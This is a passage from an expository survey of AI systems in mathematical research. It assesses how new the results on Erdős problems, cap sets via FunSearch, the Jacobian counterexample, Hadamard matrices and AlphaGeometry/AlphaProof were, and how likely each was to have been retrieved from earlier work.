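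The proof of 1196 is interesting because it takes a route experts had overlooked. The route may still have been well within their reach, and a specialist who was shown it might have needed very little further help, which would make the hint short in Gowers's sense. But the model found the route without that hint, in a subject specialists had studied closely. A forgotten paper is a much less likely explanation here than it was for 333. Recombination seems the natural grade, although a joint paper with several expert authors makes it hard to separate the model's ideas from the later human work.

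### Google DeepMind's two sweeps

Individual successes are weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. Google DeepMind twice ran an agent on hundreds of Erdős problems and published the totals.

In the first sweep, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on the 700 problems then marked open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary English and checked them with a language model, leaving 212 candidates. Mathematicians graded these and found 12 too ambiguous to classify.

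Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, which made many of them trivial. For problem 75, Bloom's site had faithfully copied the statement from a paper by Erdős, whose own wording was wrong. The remaining 13 results addressed the intended problem, but nine of them had solutions already in the literature. Aletheia had found an existing solution to five of these problems and rediscovered the answers to the other four, including 397 and 1089. Only four solutions seemed new, and two of those solved just one part of a problem.

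Four in 700 is about 0.6%. The team's experts did not think any of the four amounted to a research paper on its own. One, problem 652, followed immediately from published results. The experts thought most highly of problem 1051, which asks whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational when its terms shrink fast enough. Aletheia's proof uses a classical idea, but the team saw no sign that any particular human argument had inspired it.

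The number of new solutions also kept falling, from a high of nine, as the team and outside experts searched further. An early version of the study reported five new solutions and eight old ones, and Jiang and colleagues still give those figures in their survey from late 2026. A revision in February moved problem 935 to the old ones. More than half of the apparently new solutions have lost that status, so a claim that nobody has found an earlier proof deserves caution for some time after the announcement, at least for obscure problems.

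The second sweep used Lean proofs instead of English ones. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements that an open repository had translated into Lean. In this agent, a language model repeatedly edited a proof in response to Lean's error messages, with help from AlphaProof on smaller steps. The agent solved nine problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. That figure excludes the cost of finding out which problems the agent could solve, which required running it on all 353.

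The nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, because two are parts of problem 12 and two are parts of problem 741. One of the others, a variant of problem 26, is more general than anything Erdős asked. Experts confirmed that each Lean statement matched the intended question. For problem 125, the agent first found a proof that relied on an ambiguity in the word "density". Bloom's wording then changed to "lower density", and the agent solved the corrected version too.

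Problem 12, which Erdős and Sárközy posed in 1970, shows what the agent could do. It asks for an infinite set of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members, but that has on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ members up to $N$. The agent built the set from widely separated blocks, each inside an interval from $P$ to $1.1P$. The condition holds within each block because if $b$ and $c$ are larger than $a$, then $b+c$ is more than $2a$ and at most $2.2P$, which is less than $3a$. The sum therefore lies strictly between $2a$ and $3a$, so $a$ cannot divide it. To make the whole construction work, the proof uses sets that contain no three equally spaced numbers and the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard tool for choosing numbers with prescribed remainders.

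All of those ingredients are familiar, so the result is a fairly clear case of recombination. At least three earlier papers had studied the problem without settling this question, so it had not stayed open through neglect.

The failures also show that the agent's retrieval was sometimes unreliable. In several unfinished proofs, it relied on lemmas it described as established results in the literature, but the team found that these results did not exist. A tired reader might have accepted a confident citation in an English proof, but Lean requires a proof of every cited result, so the agent could not pass these attempts off as solutions.

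### Tao's register

Interest in the database grew quickly after the October dispute, and over the following months AI tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved. Scientific American reports that most of this help was literature search. Terence Tao started a public register to record which people or AI tools had done each part of the work.

The latest data in the register are from 30 June 2026, and according to its page, it is no longer being updated. Jiang and colleagues extracted the counts below. The "problems" column counts each problem once within a category, while the "entries" column counts every row, so two attempts at the same problem can add two entries.

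| Category | Problems | Entries | What an entry records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 | No significant human involvement and no comparable literature found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 | No significant human involvement, but comparable literature turned up afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 | No significant human involvement, with comparable literature known beforehand |
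| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 | Significant human involvement, whatever the state of the literature |
| Literature search | 77 | 84 | An AI-assisted search for earlier or related work |
| Formalization | 184 | 185 | A formal version of a listed proof or result |
| Rewriting | 9 | 10 | Help with rewriting or explaining a proof |
| Computation | 3 | 3 | Help with a calculation |

The first three rows are the most relevant to novelty. Together they have 124 entries, and for 61 of them, about half, nobody had found comparable literature. An entry moves from the first row to the second when somebody finds an older proof, so the first row can shrink without any change in the mathematics.

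The register includes partial, incorrect and unverified results as well as full solutions, and the same problem can appear in several categories, so 57 is not the number of open problems that AI has solved alone. The register also doesn't give the total number of attempts. People who try a hundred problems and solve one usually report only the one they solved, so the two DeepMind sweeps, which include the number of problems attempted, are more informative about success rates.

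### Neglect and difficulty

Tao has cautioned that Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty. A few are famous and have resisted serious effort for decades, while many others have had almost no attention, and it is hard to tell which kind a problem is without an expert review of the literature. By early 2026 he had also observed that the more of the work the AI did by itself, the easier or less original the solution tended to be.

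Tao's caveat describes most of the results up to January 2026 well, but it fits some of the later ones poorly. The first sweep supports it. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they solved had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them, except possibly 1051. Even the best model solved only two of the problems that Adamczewski and Bloom chose as interesting and difficult. Problem 12, which has a published history of attempts, and problem 1196 are evidence against the caveat.

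Neglect of a problem is a stronger reason to think its solution was easy than to think the solution was in the training data. If nobody ever worked on the problem, there may be no old proof for a model to have learned. But neglect also makes any old proof harder to find, as with problem 1089, so a failed literature search is poor evidence about whether one exists.

### Why an earlier proof does not establish copying

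If someone finds an earlier proof, the result is not historically new in Boden's sense. It may still have been new to the model, depending on how similar the two proofs are and whether the model could have seen the older one.

Probability makes the first of these more precise. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the model drew on the older proof, and let $M$ be the observation that the two proofs match. By Bayes' rule, the odds of copying after seeing the match are

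$$\frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(\text{not } C \mid M)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(M \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

If a problem has one natural short solution, independent solvers will nearly always find it. The last fraction is then close to 1, so a match is weak evidence of copying. If the proof is long and full of arbitrary choices, an accidental match is very unlikely, so a match is strong evidence of copying. Many of the Erdős solutions are short, so for them a match alone is weak evidence. A proof that differs from the older one, as GPT-5.2 Pro's answer to problem 281 did, makes direct copying even less likely.

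A case from outside Bloom's list offers stronger evidence. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, whose account Bubeck and colleagues include, asked GPT-5 an unpublished question about error-correcting codes built from graphs with $n$ points. They wanted the smallest number of checks that would keep certain patterns out of the code. GPT-5 first defended a wrong answer with several faulty arguments. When challenged, it produced an elegant proof that at least $n/2$ checks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction showing that this number is enough. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his.

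In a fresh conversation, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper. The paper was old enough to have been in the training data, and the proof matched it exactly. Guruswami and Gopalan reasonably concluded that the model had reproduced Alon's argument without identifying its source. On other attempts, however, the model had sometimes reached the right setup but proved only a weaker bound. This would be odd if it were simply reciting the proof, and suggests that it reproduced part of the proof from memory and rebuilt the rest.

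Problem 935 is the clearest case on the other side, because the dates are known. It concerns the powerful part of a number, which keeps only the prime factors that occur at least twice. One of its questions is whether the powerful part of $n(n+1)(n+2)$ can exceed every fixed multiple of $n^2$. Aletheia used solutions of the equation $x^2 - 8y^2 = 1$ and set $n = 8y^2$, so that $n+1 = x^2$. Every prime factor of $n$ and of $n+1$ then occurs at least twice, as with 8 and 9 or 288 and 289, so the powerful part includes their whole product, which is slightly more than $n^2$. Aletheia then chose $n$ so that $n+2$ is divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime, which makes the ratio of the powerful part to $n^2$ arbitrarily large.

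After the study appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, pointed out that he had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, in a comment on the page for the closely related problem 367. Aletheia ran in December, so its answer was not the first. But it cannot have copied van Doorn, because his comment was newer than the underlying model's knowledge cutoff and the logs show that Aletheia did not open the page. The two may still have a common source, since producing neighbouring powerful numbers from this kind of equation is a standard trick, and Feng and colleagues rate the whole argument as a graduate exercise.

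## Searching for objects a program can score: FunSearch and cap sets

A proof of an Erdős problem could already exist in an old paper under another name. That risk is smaller when the answer is an object with a size and specialists keep a table of the largest known examples. An object larger than the one in the table is new unless someone had already found one that large and never reported it. Cap sets have such a table, and in 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which is built around a language model, found a cap set larger than one of the table's entries.

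### Cap sets

A cap set is a collection of length-$n$ lists of 0s, 1s and 2s that contains no line. Three different lists form a line if, in each position, their three entries are all equal or all different. Equivalently, the three entries in each position add up to a multiple of 3.

For $n=2$ the lists are the nine points of a 3-by-3 grid. The points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, because any three of them sum to 11, 12, 21 or 22, not 00. Adding 22 creates the line 00, 11, 22. Each of the other four points also completes a line, so no point can be added to this cap set. No cap set in the grid has more than four points.

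The case $n=4$ is the card game Set, which Scientific American describes as the inspiration for problems of this kind. The 81 cards have four features, each with three possible values, and players look for lines. The largest group of cards without a line has 20.

Mathematicians know the exact maximum, $c_n$, only up to $n=6$, where it is 112. They also want to know how fast $c_n$ grows. Joining every list in one cap set to every list in another produces a cap set in the combined dimension, so $c_{m+n} \ge c_m c_n$, which implies that $c_n^{1/n}$ approaches a limit $C$. The lists of zeros and ones form a cap set of size $2^n$, so $C$ is at least 2. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that $C$ is at most about 2.755.

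The six-dimensional record alone gives $C \ge 112^{1/6} \approx 2.196$. Better lower bounds come from admissible sets, collections of lists that specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. According to a philosophical paper, *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), Yves Edel obtained a bound of 2.2173 in 2004, and Fred Tyrrell later raised it to 2.2180 with a SAT solver, a general-purpose program for satisfying logical constraints.

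### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A person first writes a skeleton, a short program that builds a cap set greedily, rather than asking the model for a cap set. The skeleton calls a priority function to give every list a number, then goes through the lists from highest to lowest and keeps each one that does not complete a line. The output is a valid cap set whatever the priority function does.

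The search starts from a function that gives every list the same priority. If ties go to the list that comes first in numerical order, the skeleton keeps exactly the lists of zeros and ones, which is 4 points in the grid and $2^8 = 256$ in eight dimensions. The language model rewrites only the priority function, so any improvement has to come from a better one.

The model was Codey, which Google had trained on a large amount of code. Its parameters stayed fixed throughout. Each prompt contains two earlier priority functions, with the lower-scoring one labelled version 0 and the higher-scoring one version 1, followed by the header of a version 2, whose body the model writes. An evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function, and a scorer counts the lists in the resulting cap set. The system discards functions that crash, run too long or give invalid output, and puts the rest in a pool from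 which it draws functions for later prompts.

The system favours short, high-scoring functions in the pool. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, it divides the pool into separate "islands". Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest, and restarts each with a copy of a good function from a surviving island. A typical experiment used 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators, and the results took on the order of a million samples.

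### The results and what has improved since

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 experiments reached 512.

To improve the lower bound on the limit $C$, the team had FunSearch look for admissible sets. Its first result raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three. Rotating the positions within any group left the admissible set unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller space, and reached 2.2202. Just over four-fifths of the improvement came after people had read the program and changed the search.

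These improvements are small compared with the gap. In 1,000 dimensions, the change from 2.2180 to 2.2202 multiplies the estimated size by about 2.7, and the estimate is a number with 346 digits. That change was still the largest improvement in twenty years.

*X-evolve* (2025), which describes another system that pairs a language model with evolutionary search, later raised the bound slightly. Lu's *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) raised it much more, using a recursive construction that starts from a family of 352 sets Erdős and others had built for a different problem. Lu's bound exceeds FunSearch's by about 0.009, four times FunSearch's improvement on the previous record.

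| Lower bound for $C$ | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2173 | Edel | Combining small cap sets |
| 2.2180 | Tyrrell | SAT solver |
| 2.2184 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues | FunSearch |
| 2.2202 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues | FunSearch, with the symmetry people had noticed |
| 2.2203 | *X-evolve* | Language model and evolutionary search |
| 2.22175 | Naslund | Explicit construction |
| 2.2292 | Lu | Recursive construction |

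According to Holden's *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (2026), the eight-dimensional record still stood in November 2026. Holden raised the records in two other dimensions, from 1,082 to 1,104 in dimension nine and from 5,504 to 5,744 in dimension eleven.

### Why the model could not have retrieved the cap set

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that when a model's result beats the best published one, this is a clear sign that the model did not retrieve its result. The argument is convincing for the 512-point cap set, because anyone who had found such a set earlier would have held a record in a well-known problem and could have proved it by posting a list of its points.

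The course of the search also fits this explanation. The search started from a constant function, scores rose over many generations, and only 4 of the 140 experiments reached 512. A model that had memorised the set, or a program for it, would presumably have reached 512 more often.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis gives another reason in his review of the work, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). He writes that nobody tells the model what problem it is working on or what the rest of the program does, so anything it had learned about cap sets was irrelevant. That may be slightly too strong, because FunSearch lets users describe the problem in code comments, but its designers also believe that the model made little use of such context.

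The new set did turn out to be closer to known mathematics than its discovery suggested. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had noticed a resemblance to the Hill cap, the classical 112-point cap set in six dimensions. Holden has now shown how to get one from the other. Write 2 as $-1$, which is the same number in this arithmetic. With suitable coordinates, reversing the signs of the last two entries leaves the Hill cap unchanged as a whole. Sixteen of its lists have zeros in both of those positions, and the other 96 form 48 pairs whose members differ only by that reversal. Holden replaces the two positions with four, and makes eight new lists from each of the 16 single lists and eight from each of the 48 pairs:

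$$8 \times (16 + 48) = 512.$$

After a linear change of coordinates, this is exactly the FunSearch cap set. An expert who knew the Hill cap might have needed only a short hint to find it. But Holden already knew of the 512-point set, and specialists who had known the Hill cap for decades had not extended it this way. The result is new even though a person could have reached it by extending a classical construction, and scored search is the right grade for how FunSearch found it.

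### How much the skeleton and the scorer contributed

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests in which the team removed parts of FunSearch. The goal was to find a complete admissible set of 3,003 lists, which the full system did in two of five runs. No run succeeded when the model had to write code that ordered all the lists itself, without the priority-function skeleton, or when the team dropped the evolving pool and kept sampling from the initial prompt.

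The search also did worse when the team replaced the model with a program that made random edits to priority functions. They tuned this editor so that it could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best functions, but after more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 lists short. According to figures Davis obtained, FunSearch's best run started 1,161 lists short. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the model, 75 short after about 88,500, and complete after about 1.7 million. Random editing needed more than a million programs to get within 800 lists.

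Conventional solvers also did worse than FunSearch. A SAT solver, running in parallel for at least 50 hours per instance, solved only the smallest of five test cases unaided, and three with constraints that Tyrrell had designed by hand. FunSearch solved four without added symmetry and all five with it.

The model contributed a supply of sensible code that random editing could not match. People chose the problem, the greedy method and the score, and guaranteed that every output was valid. The pool determined which ideas survived. Davis argues that even a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have no chance to use its ability, because it would only receive two functions and a request for a third.

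Davis calls the exchange between the program and the human researchers the most interesting part of the work, but gives Ellenberg, a member of the team, 99.99% of the credit for spotting the symmetry. This seems too generous to Ellenberg, because the program supplied the unusual example in which people recognised the symmetry. Fewer than 1% of the complete admissible sets of the relevant size are symmetric in this way, yet all three successful runs produced one that was.

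The review also raises the question of how many other problems the team had tried, which the paper does not report. In a comment on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, Davis wrote that some of FunSearch's developers had confirmed the review's facts, as far as they had checked, but disagreed with some of its judgments. One of those judgments, that FunSearch was among the "most niche and least promising" uses of AI in mathematics, looks weaker in hindsight.

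### AlphaEvolve and AlphaTensor

Google DeepMind extended the method in 2025 with AlphaEvolve. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) says that it uses the same basic idea with significant technical additions, and counts successes on thirteen mathematical problems, compared with four for FunSearch. The survey *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve can write in any programming language, while FunSearch concentrated on Python.

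AlphaEvolve improved a bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs as rarely as possible. A step function, a graph made of flat pieces, can describe how to divide the numbers and gives an upper bound that a program can calculate. With this bound as the score, AlphaEvolve wrote code that produced a better step function than any previously known.

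Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner then used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). With so many problems, there is less reason to suspect that they picked a few successes. But the study does not show what the same people could have found with the same resources and no AI. Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that nobody can judge the benefit of a language model without that comparison.

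AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, shows why the comparison matters. It searched for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) using fewer multiplications. The standard method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. A program can check such a method exactly and count its multiplications, so the search works like a game with a score. AlphaTensor learned to play it through reinforcement learning, and in 2022 DeepMind announced several new algorithms.

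Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer then showed that standard combinatorial search could find some of the algorithms, as Mossel recounts. The algorithms were still new, but this suggests that some had been missing from the literature because nobody had searched in the right way, not because they were beyond ordinary methods. Kauers and Moosbauer did already know that better algorithms existed, which in Gowers's terms is a short hint that can save a great deal of work. For FunSearch, the evidence suggests that the results were beyond ordinary methods, because both the random edits and the SAT solver fell well short.

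### The Jacobian counterexample

Two finds from the summer of 2026 are also easy to check, though it is less clear that scored search produced them.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials. The map that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x+y^2,\,y)$ is a simple example. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches area near each point, is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2y\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1$$

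everywhere. The map also has a polynomial inverse, which sends $(u,v)$ to $(u-v^2,\,v)$. The conjecture was that this always happens: if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse and therefore never sends two points to the same place.

Polynomial maps that merge points are easy to write down, and so are ones with a constant determinant. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that nobody had found a map with both properties. Well-known mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, had published proofs of the Jacobian conjecture that turned out to contain subtle errors.

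Levent Alpöge found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, a map of degree 7 from three-dimensional complex space to itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the determinant is $-2$ everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same point. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case remains open, and Liu notes that experts care about it most.

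Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* shows that a few lines of computer algebra are enough to check the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies it in Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. It reports that Alpöge's announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map.

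Retrieval is very unlikely, because a counterexample this short to such a famous conjecture would not have stayed obscure for long after publication. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* describes a small experiment that supports this. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, and Claude replied that no counterexample existed. Cook does not give the model version, so the reply is weak evidence about Fable 5 itself, but it suggests that the usual training texts described the problem as open.

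It is harder to say how Claude reached the map. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that FunSearch works best when the score shows gradual improvement, and a cap set of 500 points is better than one of 490. The search for this map has no obvious score of that kind. A map whose determinant is almost constant may be nowhere near a counterexample, and a map with a constant determinant that never sends two points to the same place only fits the conjecture. Blind trial and error with a scorer is therefore a poor explanation, and some mathematical reasoning probably narrowed the choice. A computer can check the finished formula in moments, but the check does not show how much reasoning there was or who did it.

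### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The smallest interesting one has the rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The order of a Hadamard matrix (its number of rows) must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every multiple of 4. For about twenty years the smallest undecided order was 668.

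On 12 August 2026, Alpöge, P. Voinov and Saul Reynolds-Haertle, working with Claude, announced on X Hadamard matrices of order 668 and of the other eleven undecided orders below 2,000. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, reports that some colleagues were annoyed by this "one-tweet mathematics", in which the post more or less is the result. But the post contained enough to verify the result. For order 668, a computer has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows and confirm that each pair agrees in 334 positions.

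The announcement did not explain how the team had found the matrices. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, verified all twelve and worked backwards from their structure. Each uses an arrangement that Goethals and Seidel devised decades ago, in which four smaller blocks fill a fixed pattern. At order 668, the arrangement also has a border four entries wide, and each block comes from one sequence of 166 signs. A search therefore needs to find only $4 \times 166 = 664$ signs, rather than the $668^2 = 446{,}224$ in the full matrix.

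The sequences must also satisfy a numerical condition. For every nonzero cyclic shift, multiplying each of the four sequences entry by entry by its shifted copy and adding up all the products must give $-4$. A program can measure how far a candidate is from meeting this condition, so the problem suits scored search much better than the Jacobian conjecture does. The Goethals–Seidel pattern has the same role as FunSearch's skeleton, since it turns any sequences that meet the condition into a valid matrix.

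Egan and colleagues found traces of the search in five of the twelve matrices, whose sequences have an unusually even spread of frequencies, like white noise. They estimate that at most one comparable solution in $2^{57}$ would be this even by chance, so the team that produced the matrices had probably restricted its search to such sequences. The matrix of order 668 shows no such restriction and none of the extra symmetry that would have reduced the number of free signs.

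Egan and colleagues soon used computer searches to construct matrices at sixteen more orders that were open in the published literature, although others had already posted some of them. Other researchers settled another 22 orders while their paper was in preparation, and the smallest undecided order is now 2,396. These successes suggest that known patterns could produce more matrices than people had found with them. They don't show that the same searches would have found a matrix of order 668, because several relied on symmetries that the 668 matrix lacks.

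Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of open problems for testing AI, provisionally marked order 668 as solved by AI. It will change the label if the team reports that people contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas.

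## Learning from machine-made problems: AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

FunSearch improved its programs while its language model's parameters stayed fixed. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, by contrast, updated their parameters through training, mostly on machine-generated proofs. Their best-known tests were International Mathematical Olympiad problems, whose answers the organisers already knew, so their solutions settled no open questions. But the developers described the training data in unusual detail, which makes it easier than with commercial models to judge whether a solution was new to the system.

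### How AlphaGeometry makes its theorems

Many olympiad geometry proofs need an auxiliary construction, such as a point that is not in the problem statement. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the problem of proving that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal in a triangle $ABC$ where $AB = AC$.

To prove that a triangle $ABC$ with $AB = AC$ has equal angles at $B$ and $C$, AlphaGeometry first runs a deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules to the known facts until it finds nothing new. In this case, the engine stops without a proof. A language model then adds $D$, the midpoint of $BC$, and the engine runs again. Triangles $ABD$ and $ACD$ now have three matching sides, because $AB = AC$, $BD = DC$ and both contain $AD$. They are therefore congruent, so their angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. Since $D$ lies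 on $BC$, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

The ancient geometer Pappus proved the same theorem without an extra point, by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. So whether a proof needs an extra point depends partly on the engine's rules.

The team generated examples by machine to teach the language model which points to add. A program draws a random diagram using steps such as "take the midpoint" or "take the centroid", and the engine deduces everything it can. The program then traces each conclusion back to the starting facts and points that its proof needs. If the proof uses a point that isn't needed to state the conclusion, the program treats that point as an auxiliary construction.

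Suppose a random diagram contains an isosceles triangle $ABC$ and the midpoint $D$ of its base. The engine deduces that the base angles are equal, using $D$ in the proof. The theorem involves only $A$, $B$ and $C$, so the program removes $D$ from the assumptions and makes constructing it a step of the proof. A model that learns to write the proof from the statement must therefore learn to add $D$.

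The engine also handles angles, ratios and distances as linear equations. From $a-b=b-c$ and $d-c=a-d$, for example, it deduces that $b=d$, because both equal the average of $a$ and $c$.

Trinh and colleagues ran the generator on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million included an auxiliary construction. The longest proof had 247 steps. They trained a small language model, with 151 million parameters, only on these examples, so its training data contained no human-written mathematics.

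None of the 30 olympiad problems in the main test appeared among the 100 million theorems. Nearly 20 problems from a larger collection of textbook exercises and famous theorems did appear, even though the program had drawn its diagrams at random. This is direct evidence that a machine can arrive at a known theorem without copying it. Most of the other theorems have probably never been written down, but that may be because many of them are as uninteresting as the product of two random 50-digit numbers.

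### The olympiad score and some simpler rivals

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems, all from olympiads since 2000. The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 and the average silver medallist 22.9. The engine alone solved 14, and adding human-written construction rules raised this to 18. AlphaGeometry's proof of one 2004 problem never used the assumption that a certain point was a midpoint, so it proved a more general theorem than the translated problem required.

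The strongest earlier method in the original comparison was Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s. It turns a diagram into polynomial equations and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved 10 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it on a laptop and found that it solved 15, including two that AlphaGeometry had missed. Combined with AlphaGeometry's own deduction engine, it solved 21 without any neural network.

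Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced the language model with random choices. Adding random points and rerunning a deduction engine solved 25 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, solved 28 by prioritizing points with useful properties, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle. They also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, where three points were taken to lie on a line without justification. The deduction engine's output deserves less trust than that of Lean's kernel, which is a much smaller program.

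| Method | Problems solved out of 30 | Uses a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone | 14 | No |
| Wu's method, as Sinha and colleagues ran it | 15 | No |
| Deduction engine with human-written construction rules | 18 | No |
| Wu's method and the deduction engine | 21 | No |
| AlphaGeometry | 25, or 24 without the faulty proof | Yes |
| Random points with a faster engine | 25 | No |
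| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 | Yes |
| HAGeo | 28 | No |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | Yes |

The comparison somewhat favors random points over the language model. Duan and colleagues had rewritten the deduction engine, making it about 20 times as fast and able to handle two names for the same point, so the engine accounts for some of their method's success. On their larger test of 409 problems, the random-point method solved 204 and AlphaGeometry solved 177, but they ran AlphaGeometry with a much narrower search than its developers had used.

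Even so, the result gives some indication of how hard the constructions were to find. Duan and colleagues allowed 4,096 attempts per problem. If one attempt in a list of 4,096 works, 12 bits are enough to identify it, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. The hint is therefore short by a version of Gowers's measure that replaces the expert with the engine. AlphaGeometry's constructions did not come from human solutions, but they may not have required much insight for most of these problems.

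### AlphaGeometry 2

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which was trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. The random diagrams were up to twice as large as before, and half of the proofs contained auxiliary constructions, up from 9%. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems drawn from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, slightly more than the average gold medallist's 40.9, while its engine alone solved 16.

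The team again chose not to start from human problems, partly to rule out contamination and partly so that the machine-made theorems could go beyond what people had explored. But some of the language models in AlphaGeometry 2 started from versions of Google's Gemini already trained on ordinary mathematical text. These models learned slightly different skills from the ones trained from scratch, and combining the two kinds solved more problems. Human writing therefore seems to have helped a little, which makes AlphaGeometry 2 a less pure example of learning from machine-made problems than the original AlphaGeometry.

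AlphaGeometry's failures show a limit that more synthetic theorems would not remove. Two of the unsolved problems normally call for advanced techniques such as inversion, which can turn circles into lines. The engine had no rules for these techniques, and the language model could not add them because it only suggests new points. The system therefore could not reach the top grade, new construction.

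### AlphaProof's practice problems

In plane geometry, a program can draw a random diagram and list the facts that follow from it. Algebra and number theory have no equally convenient source of problems. AlphaZero could generate practice games indefinitely because every chess game starts from the same position, but mathematics has no single starting position from which all the interesting theorems follow. AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero's method to Lean, therefore started from problems written by people.

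Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe three stages of training. The 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib. Finally, it practised on some 80 million Lean statements, which the team had produced by using a Gemini model to translate about a million human-written problems.

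The translator produced so many statements because it wrote several versions of each problem. Many were wrong; on 50 representative olympiad problems, a single translation was correct 60% of the time. But a mistranslation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. For example, AlphaProof could still practice on the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero.

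For each attempt, a scheduler chose a statement and whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. The network suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained, and a tree search explored the most promising sequences. The steps of each proof or disproof that Lean accepted became training examples, and the system discarded failed attempts. During this stage, 90% of the examples came from AlphaProof's successes and 10% from Mathlib.

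The scheduler favoured statements that AlphaProof had solved in some recent attempts but not in others, because reinforcement learning needs such problems. As the network improved, problems it had rarely solved became useful practice for harder ones.

There is good evidence that this practice taught the network something search alone did not provide. The final network solved about 30% of a set of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

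Contamination is harder to rule out for those past problems than it was for AlphaGeometry, because the pretraining text may have included English solutions to some of them. The team removed all Lean code from that text and dropped practice problems that were too similar to the test problems. AlphaProof therefore could not have copied a formal proof, but it might have learned an idea from an English solution.

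### Training on variants of one problem

When ordinary search could not solve a problem, AlphaProof trained further on variants of it, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini, guided by 791 examples, wrote simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous statements, while another program systematically changed the assumptions and goals. Together they produced hundreds of thousands of variants of a single problem, and AlphaProof practised on these while continuing to attempt the original.

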